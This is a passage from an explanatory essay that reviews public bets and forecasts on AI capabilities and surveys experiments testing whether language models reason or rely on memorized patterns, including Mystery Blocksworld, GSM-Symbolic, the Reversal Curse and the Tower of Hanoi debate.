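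Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would win the bet by the end of 2023, as judged by Surge AI's Edwin Chen, but none did. When Surge AI reran the prompts in early 2024, DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images and the farmer in two. It failed on the other three prompts, though two of the fox images came close. Midjourney failed on all 50 images.

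In December 2024, somebody used Google's Imagen 3 to make pictures that came closer. Alexander later scored them three out of five but couldn't reach Chen for a ruling. On the final day, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern ruled for Alexander, accepting a ball of doubtful color as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Alexander won the bet, but by the raters' standard his original guess of a few months was far too optimistic. Vitor's position fared worse, because he had accepted the five prompts as a fair test of something he thought would take human-level AI, and a model well short of that passed. The result doesn't show that scale made the difference, because the models were of different kinds. DALL-E 2 was a separate diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits the prompt. OpenAI built GPT-4o's image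 generator into the language model.

### Do five prompts show mastery?

Alexander opened his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but objected to the word "master". Marcus had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid. He argued that developers can train a model on extra examples of any known problem, and that these five prompts had been public for three years.

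Marcus then gave GPT-4o a new prompt for a picture of five characters in a row on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor with a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. When Marcus had the model check its own pictures, it misread them. He says he found half a dozen clear counterexamples in less than an hour, including some that involved labeling the parts of an object.

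Marcus also reports a success that bears more directly on contamination. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. This prompt is about as complicated as those in the bet and, as far as anyone knows, new. One picture is a very small sample, but it is hard to explain if the model had only learned the five famous scenes. The stage prompt is much harder, with five figures in a fixed order and something odd about each. Two of the errors in the first picture also made it more ordinary, by giving a man two arms and a bicycle wheels, as Marcus's theory of generalization by similarity would predict.

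Alexander found a similar limit. GPT-4o failed on a prompt for a fox with lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't remember all of it, and he expected the errors to go away once a model could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. He admitted he couldn't prove it. Both accounts predict more errors as the number of parts grows. They differ on strange but simple scenes, which should be easy if the problem is memory and hard if it is distance from the training examples. Nobody in this exchange tested that difference systematically.

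Marcus blamed "limitations inherent in LLMs" and predicted that people would still find such counterexamples easily at the end of 2027. He invited Alexander to bet on it. In 2022 he had offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, but Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Both men expect some failures to exist, but they might disagree about how long it would take to find them. Marcus's figure of half a dozen in under an hour would be a reasonable starting point for a bet on that.

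### The MATH forecasts

Professional forecasters have less of a thesis to defend than Marcus or Alexander. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had released a set of competition problems called MATH, started a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that the forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 30, 2022. By then Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, had scored 50.3%.

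The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly bold to Steinhardt. He had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, to predict the 2026 score, and 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of their forecast. When his group first released MATH, at least one person had told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, where they expected 57.1% and the best model got about 68%. Progress was somewhat slower than they had predicted on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

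Google published the Minerva result on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Any forecast for a single date has this problem when progress comes in jumps. The comparison with 2025 is more reliable because a delay of a day or a month would not have changed it.

The forecasts for the following year were much better. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt scored the predictions he had registered in July 2022. The best MATH result in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. People can evidently learn from one large surprise, so not everyone underestimated progress every year. Steinhardt credited most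 of the MMLU gain to scaling, and thought that training on step-by-step solutions had also contributed a good deal to the MATH gain.

### Seven milestones on LessWrong

In April 2022, two months before Minerva, a post on LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years above 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both studied trends in AI, thought this strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, staked up to $1,000 on the claim that no more than one of seven things would happen by January 1, 2026:

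- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt each
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run that used more than 10³⁰ calculations or a billion dollars' worth of hardware
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed
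- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered even odds for that date. For 2030 they wanted three to one in their favor. Two people took the bet.

By November Barnett expected to lose, and he wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that he had changed his views substantially. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, both before the deadline. By the end of 2025, models had scored above 90% on MATH and reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, which would probably have been enough to decide the bet against them without the dishes and Tesla conditions.

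Barnett later called the bet a bad one even for somebody who expected slow progress. He pointed out that random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so 80% doesn't require great competence, and that anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen his predictions were poor. He also saw a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and changing the economy. His loss is strong evidence against the view that those tests were out of reach, but only weak evidence for the dangerous AI that the original post was about.

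A more recent bet on the same forum concerned how long a task a model can complete. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, bet Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that horizons would level off before eight hours. Wyeth conceded in 2026, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6. Optimists also underestimated time horizons. A METR employee published predictions on January 14, 2026, when the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours. Only weeks later, the employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software predictions already felt much too conservative.

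### The economics exam

By January 2023 Barnett had changed sides. The economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT the midterm from his labor economics course. Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* reports that it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan was unimpressed. He expected slow improvement because, as he estimated in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver, and he saw no strong reason to treat AI as an exception.

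Caplan and Barnett bet $500. By January 30, 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, one attempt each, and grade them as he would a student's. Barnett would win if the AI got an A or A- on at least five. He could appeal a flawed exam or an unfair grade to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who could have it replaced.

The bet looked lost within three months. Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* graded GPT-4's answers to the same exam at 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. GPT-4 got full marks for stating what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued in the course readings. It did worst on a question about licensing car mechanics, where it failed to apply basic supply and demand and got 3 out of 10. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and a mixture of As and Bs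 by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He refused to concede because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning through luck. If the exams were independent, a model with about a 90% chance of an A on each would give him roughly those odds.

Caplan had posted the exam with suggested answers, so GPT-4 might have seen it, though friends assured him that it hadn't. He then tried the first exam for a new course, and reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 got the highest score in the class. This is some of the best evidence from the period against the contamination explanation, because the questions were new and the grader stood to lose money if GPT-4 did well.

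Caplan based his mistaken prediction on the track record of hyped technologies in general, not on any particular defect in language models. Alexander also relied on a track record, that of lists of model failures. The two records supported opposite predictions, and the narrower one, Alexander's, was more accurate in this case.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has a larger bet running with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when they agreed to it on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage list the tasks, which range from fairly ordinary to nearly superhuman, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They include following a new film and explaining its plot twists, answering questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text, writing obituaries of New York Times quality without making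 things up, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two others are writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The hardest are producing a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, all with little or no human help, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

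The two men left out physical tasks. A panel of judges has broad discretion, and the system may use about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of a person's work per task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they softened and clarified it. The AI must get 20 out of 20 papers from different fields right, but only on proofs that build on results in libraries of formal mathematics or that require only a little reading beyond them.

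The loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17% in January 2025. Much of the gap between those figures probably comes from the three tasks that call for prize-level work, which are the book, the screenplay and the discovery. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it would need to manage at least one of these three. Because he could lose even if a model did nearly everything that an office requires, a Marcus win would be weak evidence for a limit on ordinary reasoning. Both men have agreed in advance that a Brundage win would be strong evidence of general intelligence, which makes the bet more useful than most. The bet is still open, and the judges may take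 months after the deadline to decide.

### Alexander's five probabilities

Alexander listed five forecasts of his own when he declined Marcus's bet on GPT-4. Three concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. One mentions the neurosymbolic systems Marcus favors, which combine neural networks with explicit rules.

| Forecast, June 2022 | Probability | Standing, December 2026 |
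|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than the best of 2022 | 97% | Correct |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and perhaps beats a ten-year-old | 66% | Arguable, with no agreed test |
| The first generally accepted AGI descends from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| The same, without a paradigm shift to deliberately added neurosymbolic systems | 66% | Open |
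| The same, with no further paradigm shift at all beyond the bare minimum, such as longer inputs | 40% | Open |

We learn little from the one clear success, because almost anyone would have thought it very likely. The second forecast is the one that matters for failure lists. It looks good if the standard is a ten-year-old, since GPT-4 had already answered all 15 of the old prompts. It looks much worse if "few or no embarrassing errors" means that a determined critic can't find any. Alexander didn't say which questions he had in mind or who would judge the answers.

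In the last forecast, Alexander gave only a 40% chance that AGI would need no further paradigm shift, so the best-known defender of the scaling argument thought it more likely than not that AGI would need one. The forecast will be hard to score even if everybody agrees that AGI has arrived, because somebody would have to decide whether reasoning models were a paradigm shift and whether an LLM that works with proof-checking software is neurosymbolic.

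### Forecasts that came too early

Skeptics have also won some of these arguments. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* how he publicly rejected the prediction and how an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. No such system had appeared by the end of 2025.

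AI can miss a forecast date without having reached a limit, as it did on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved "no", with a best result of around 49%. Within nine months of the deadline, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier.

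Alexander's worst miss was about scale. When Vitor challenged him in June 2022, Vitor reminded him that two years earlier he had expected GPT-like models to have 100 trillion parameters by about then. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, had 540 billion, about half a percent of that. Alexander had also given 100 trillion as the parameter count of the human brain, a guess he called irresponsible, so this was roughly the size at which he thought a GPT might begin to rival a brain. The sizes of GPT-4 and GPT-4o are secret, but by the middle of 2022 models had already become much better at mathematics without growing nearly as much as he had expected. One reason is Minerva's extra mathematical training.

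## Experiments that alter or generate the problems

Changing the problems is a better way to test whether a model has a general method or just remembers the answers than re-running a list or betting on five published prompts. One way is to alter the names, numbers or wording but keep the method of solution the same, so that a remembered answer no longer fits. Another is to write a program that generates new problems of any size and a program that checks the answers. The experimenter can then make the problems gradually harder and see where the model starts to fail.

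A lower score on the altered problems doesn't prove that the model had memorized the originals, because the alteration may have made the problems harder. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, and most people would also play a familiar game worse if somebody replaced all its terms with nonsense words. Much of the argument over these experiments is about whether the alteration removed only the benefit of memorization.

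### Detecting contamination

The direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for long strings of words that also occur in the test. This search misses paraphrases and translations, and few outsiders can do it because most developers keep their data secret. Outsiders therefore look for signs of contamination in the model's scores.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models tested did worse on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. The 2024 questions had been online longer, so the models may have seen more of them in training. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, though, so chance could account for some of the gap.

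Oren and colleagues (2023) devised a test for whether a model was trained on a benchmark, and it needs no new questions. The order of the questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should not tend to give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The tester compares the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order with the probabilities it gives to *m* random orders. If *k* of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the chance of the published order ranking this high or higher with an uncontaminated model is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). If the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffles, that chance is 1%. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and it can only detect contamination if the copy in the training data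 kept the published order.

Neither method detects training on similar problems. Even if a program generates a puzzle after a model has been trained, the training data can include thousands of puzzles of the same kind. If LeCun is right that developers patch their models, a new version of a popular puzzle may still measure the effect of the patching.

### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is a standard exercise in automated planning, the branch of AI that deals with finding sequences of actions. The task is to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given arrangement, moving only blocks at the top of a stack. In 2022 Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University released PlanBench, a set of planning tests that includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the words with misleading ones, so that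 picking up a block becomes "attack". An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions because it uses only the rules.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten LLMs that were not reasoning models on both versions. The best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none reached 5% on the disguised ones. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved about 35% of the plain problems but only one of the 600 disguised ones. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back, GPT-4 solved only 10%. The researchers concluded that these models were approximately retrieving plans from memory.

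OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, a week before. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Since the disguise had been public for two years, the group made a new one from random strings of characters, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%, where earlier models had scored zero. Contamination may explain part of the drop from 52.8% to 37.3% (the prompt format had also changed), but it can't explain the improvement over earlier models.

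The group then found new limits. On 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which took at least 20 steps to solve, o1-preview solved 23.6%. Of 100 impossible problems, it recognized 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54. It also cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all the regular problems in about a quarter of a second each. The group's follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), describes reasoning models as much better but still fallible, and recommends that an outside program check their plans.

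These limits didn't last long either. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The disguise again consisted of random strings.

| System | Plain problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
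|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The planner Scorpion Maidu had won one of the competition's main tracks, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is remarkable for a system not built for planning. But Gemini also needed far more computing power than Scorpion Maidu, which ran on one processor core for at most half an hour per problem.

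Corrêa and colleagues also checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning for signs that it recognized the domains. In four of the eight, including Blocksworld, the model regularly worked out from the rules which well-known puzzle lay behind the random strings. It never identified the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition could have helped by letting the model use a strategy from its training data, but if that explained the good results, the disguise should have hurt much more in the domains it never identified.

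*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without outside help on PlanBench's own problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with a formal planning method, so the weakness hasn't disappeared from every recent model. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi reported on an LLM that still depended heavily on familiar words. They renamed the terms of Blocksworld a few at a time, which didn't change the shortest plans. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original terms to 40% with all of them renamed. It never refused to answer, but it produced more malformed and impossible moves.

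### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) similarly altered problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. But GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the originals and the variants, so the best models of 2024 evidently no longer had this weakness, even without reasoning training.

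Accuracy dropped much more when the researchers added a detail that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With such details added, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 95% to 63% and o1-preview's from about 95% to 77%. Some smaller models lost as much as 65 points.

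Memorized answers are a poor explanation for this drop, because a model that mechanically followed the original solution would have ignored the small kiwis and got the right total. The mistake looks more like a habit of using every number in the text, which is sensible for school exercises, where nearly every number matters. Warning the model that some details may be irrelevant would test this. If the warning removed most of the errors, they would be better evidence of what the model expects of a school problem than of whether it can reason. o1-preview's smaller drop suggests that reasoning training helps, but 77% is still a bad score on problems for children.

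### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) reversed questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly. Given the names of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time. When given the parents from those correct answers and asked for their famous children, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

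This could just mean that people write more about Tom Cruise than about his mother. To rule that out, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts that always came in the same order, such as a description followed by the name of the person it fitted. The model correctly answered about 97% of the questions that kept this order and almost none that reversed it. On the reversed questions, it gave the right answer no higher probability than a random one, and larger models did no better. However, models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure didn't come from an inability to make the inference.

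A plausible explanation is that training on "A is B" adjusts the network to produce B after A, but nothing in that sentence trains it to produce A after B. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) removed much of the problem, without needing larger models, by also training on text in reverse order with names kept intact. A reasoning model could also get around the problem by listing possible sons and recalling each one's mother, and a model with a search engine can look the answer up. Still, the original experiment provides one of the clearest cases in this dispute of an error that greater size did not fix.

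### Long multiplication

Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, generated problems that require many steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. They used multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a task of picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbors. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but almost never succeeded with four or five digits. After training on 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the sizes it had been trained on but still failed on larger ones.

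The researchers also drew each calculation as a network of small steps, and found that correct answers tended to contain pieces of calculation that were common in the training data. They concluded that the models were matching these pieces and had not learned the general procedure, and they supported this with theorems about how errors grow. The result for the practiced sizes fits this view well. If GPT-3 had learned long multiplication, one more digit should have lowered its accuracy only a little, but its accuracy collapsed.

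Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest a different explanation for the errors of newer models. At each step of a long addition, a model has to pick out two digits and a carry and ignore everything else. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, do this with a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the weights are always slightly off, that these inaccuracies add up as the task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. If *c* is the length of the task, *r* a noise rate and *q* the number of directions in which a plausible error can go, the probability of a fully correct answer depends only on *q* and *rc*². For *q* = 2 it is

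1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

This stays close to 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly. A model could therefore have the right procedure and still nearly always fail on long problems.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted well for reversing a list and for a chain of calculations in which each result goes into the next multiplication and addition. Dziri and colleagues had thought transformers might be unable to do chained calculations like these. The stronger Gemini model stayed accurate on longer problems than the weaker one. But the formula failed completely on one task, and with two adjustable numbers it is fairly easy to fit a curve that starts high and goes down. The good fit makes accumulated noise plausible, but doesn't show that it is what happens inside the network.

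### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, released by a group at Apple in June 2025, caused more argument than any other experiment of this kind. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The most discussed was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

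To move *n* discs, you move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, then the largest, then the *n* − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore twice the number for *n* − 1 discs plus one, which works out to 2*ⁿ* − 1. Each added disc roughly doubles the length of the answer, although the method stays the same. Seven discs take 127 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

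Shojaee and colleagues mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer and 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The models solved small towers but began to fail at seven or eight discs, and their accuracy soon fell to zero. Their reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then shortened near the point of collapse, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with ten discs, yet with twelve it went wrong before move 50. In another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, it usually went wrong around move four of an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers" to reasoning that generalizes.

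In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating". He saw in it the same failure to generalize beyond the training examples that he had been describing since 1998, and noted that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the best-known reply, a short comment that Lawsen wrote mostly with Claude Opus. One of its objections was that long answers don't fit within the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens leave room for 12 discs but not for 13, so a failure on a larger tower shows nothing about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the towers with more than 12 discs. But an answer for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit. He argued that the models stopped early because they misjudged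 how much they could write, and cited one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 with eight discs, when the model still had plenty of space left. This is a good reply to the claim about hard limits but a weaker one to the claim about stopping early, because a model that skips the working and guesses the list of moves will also make a mistake near the beginning.

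Lawsen was right about the river-crossing puzzle. With a boat that holds three, it has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original experiment counted the models' answers to these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models were already failing with three pairs, so the mistake barely weakens their conclusion.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state the general method, but they may have remembered it, since the program appears in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to know whether a model can carry out the steps itself, not whether it can write a program that does.

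So the two sides are partly talking about different abilities: knowing a method and carrying it out without mistakes. The finding that giving models the solution method didn't help fits this reading, because instructions are of little use to someone who already knows them but keeps making mistakes. Shojaee and colleagues found the same with a less famous puzzle about jumping checkers, which makes it less likely that the models had just memorized the method for Hanoi. But the results still point to trouble carrying out the steps, which is a narrower problem than an inability to reason.

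Simple slips can't fully explain the failures, though. According to Marcus, Claude solved a little under 80% of the towers with seven discs and almost none with eight. If every move carried the same independent risk of error, 80% success over the 127 moves needed for seven discs would imply about 64% over the 255 needed for eight. Raju and Netrapalli's formula allows a steeper fall, to 33% with *q* = 2 and 17% with *q* = 4. Even 17% isn't close to zero, so something else probably changed between seven and eight discs. Random choice of words doesn't seem to be the cause, since DeepSeek-R1 did no better at temperature zero.

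### Should a machine do better than people?

Many people can't solve the eight-disc puzzle without a mistake either. Marcus acknowledged this as a weakness in the paper's argument, but he didn't think it excused the models. He wrote that we invented calculators and computers to do long, tedious work reliably, and that an artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with that reliability. He added that people often fail because they run out of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a machine with gigabytes of it.

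This seems a reasonable demand on a product, since nobody should rely on a system that sometimes makes basic arithmetic mistakes. But if failing at eight discs doesn't show that a person can't reason, the same failure can't by itself show that a model can't. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, gave Marcus a different answer. He said the group's case rested on what they saw in the models' reasoning, which they considered neither logical nor intelligent, and did not depend on people having no limits. That is a better argument, but it needs evidence about how the models fail as well as how often.

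### Later tests of the same puzzles

Asking for only a few moves at a time tests whether the length of the answer causes the failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed with about eight discs, so a shorter answer wasn't enough. When two copies of the model took turns, they did even worse and often got stuck moving the same discs back and forth.

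Their river-crossing results were very different. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably brought 100 pairs across, which takes almost 200 crossings. The hardest cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three, probably because a boat for four allows a simple routine where two pairs cross and one comes back, while with the smaller boat the solver has to search for one of very few safe sequences. The number of moves is therefore a bad measure of a puzzle's difficulty, within one kind of puzzle and between kinds.

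In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures on towers of 2 to 12 discs by cause. A panel of LLMs judged whether the model behind each answer had given up, with a statement that the task was too long, or had attempted a solution and made mistakes. Giving up accounted for 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 66% for DeepSeek-R1, 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

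Lawsen's explanation therefore works fairly well for the two models that the Apple group studied most closely, but badly for several others. Igbinedion and colleagues also found that models gave up less than half as often after extra training on complete solutions. This suggests that giving up was a habit learned in training, which would also help explain the sudden drop after seven discs. But the remaining failures are real mistakes, and changing how the models judge the length of a task will not remove them.

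*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both stayed reliable on the river crossing puzzle, where most of the others often failed from the second level on. Every model solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed that level but did best at finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long set of logical conditions. Almost no model solved a Sudoku at any level, though the answer had to be a string of 81 digits, so a single copying error would have made it wrong.

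Utsho and colleagues take the sudden drops as a sign of brittle rules of thumb, since they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. Their own arithmetic doesn't support this inference. They note that a model that gets each step right with probability *p* will complete *L* steps with a probability of about *pᴸ*. With *p* = 0.999, that gives 88% for seven discs, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve, so a solver with a good method and a small, constant error rate would also seem to collapse.

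### What became of the failures

| Failure | Later results | What changed along with it |
|---|---|---|
| School problems with new numbers | Gone in GPT-4o by 2024 | Neither reasoning training nor tools |
| Disguised Blocksworld with three to five blocks | Gone in the best models | Reasoning training |
| Plans of 20 steps or more | Moved to much larger problems | Reasoning training |
| Tower of Hanoi without tools | Moved to more discs in some models | Reasoning training |
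| Tower of Hanoi with a program | Gone | Tools |
| Irrelevant details in word problems | Smaller in o1-preview, but still there | Reasoning training |
| Lower scores with unfamiliar words | Small in Gemini 3.1 Pro, large in some others | Mostly reasoning training |
| Facts learned in only one direction | Still there after ordinary training | Text in reverse order fixes much of it |

Reasoning training appears so often in the table partly because nearly all strong models since late 2024 have had it, so the table can't show that it was the cause. The Apple experiment gives better evidence, because it compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model V3. At equal inference compute, the versions without reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning versions won on medium ones. All of them scored zero on hard puzzles, so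 reasoning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Since the models in each pair have the same underlying network, a larger network can't explain the gain on medium puzzles.

o1-preview's improvement over its predecessors supports the same conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had built it on a version of GPT-4o, which had solved 35.5% of the plain Blocksworld problems and none of the disguised ones. If they were right, the improvement came from reasoning training and longer answers, since the base model hardly grew. Corrêa and colleagues likewise credit GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 mainly to reasoning training, but those two models may differ in many other ways.

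Tools can remove a limit that training has only raised. A model that can run its own program can solve any Tower of Hanoi puzzle small enough for the computer to handle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved a 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake and without the model running its own program. For each move, MAKER makes several fresh calls to an LLM and accepts an answer once it leads by a set number of votes.

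This works because voting reduces errors very quickly. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and an answer needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))*ᵏ*), as long as the calls err independently. With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three, that is about one mistake in a million moves. With a lead of four, the chance of any mistake in the entire tower is about 1%. So an LLM that can't get through 255 moves in a single call may still be accurate enough on individual moves to get through a million with voting. But people designed the voting and the division into single moves, so Marcus could fairly call MAKER a hybrid rather than a pure LLM.

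## Benchmarks followed over several generations of models

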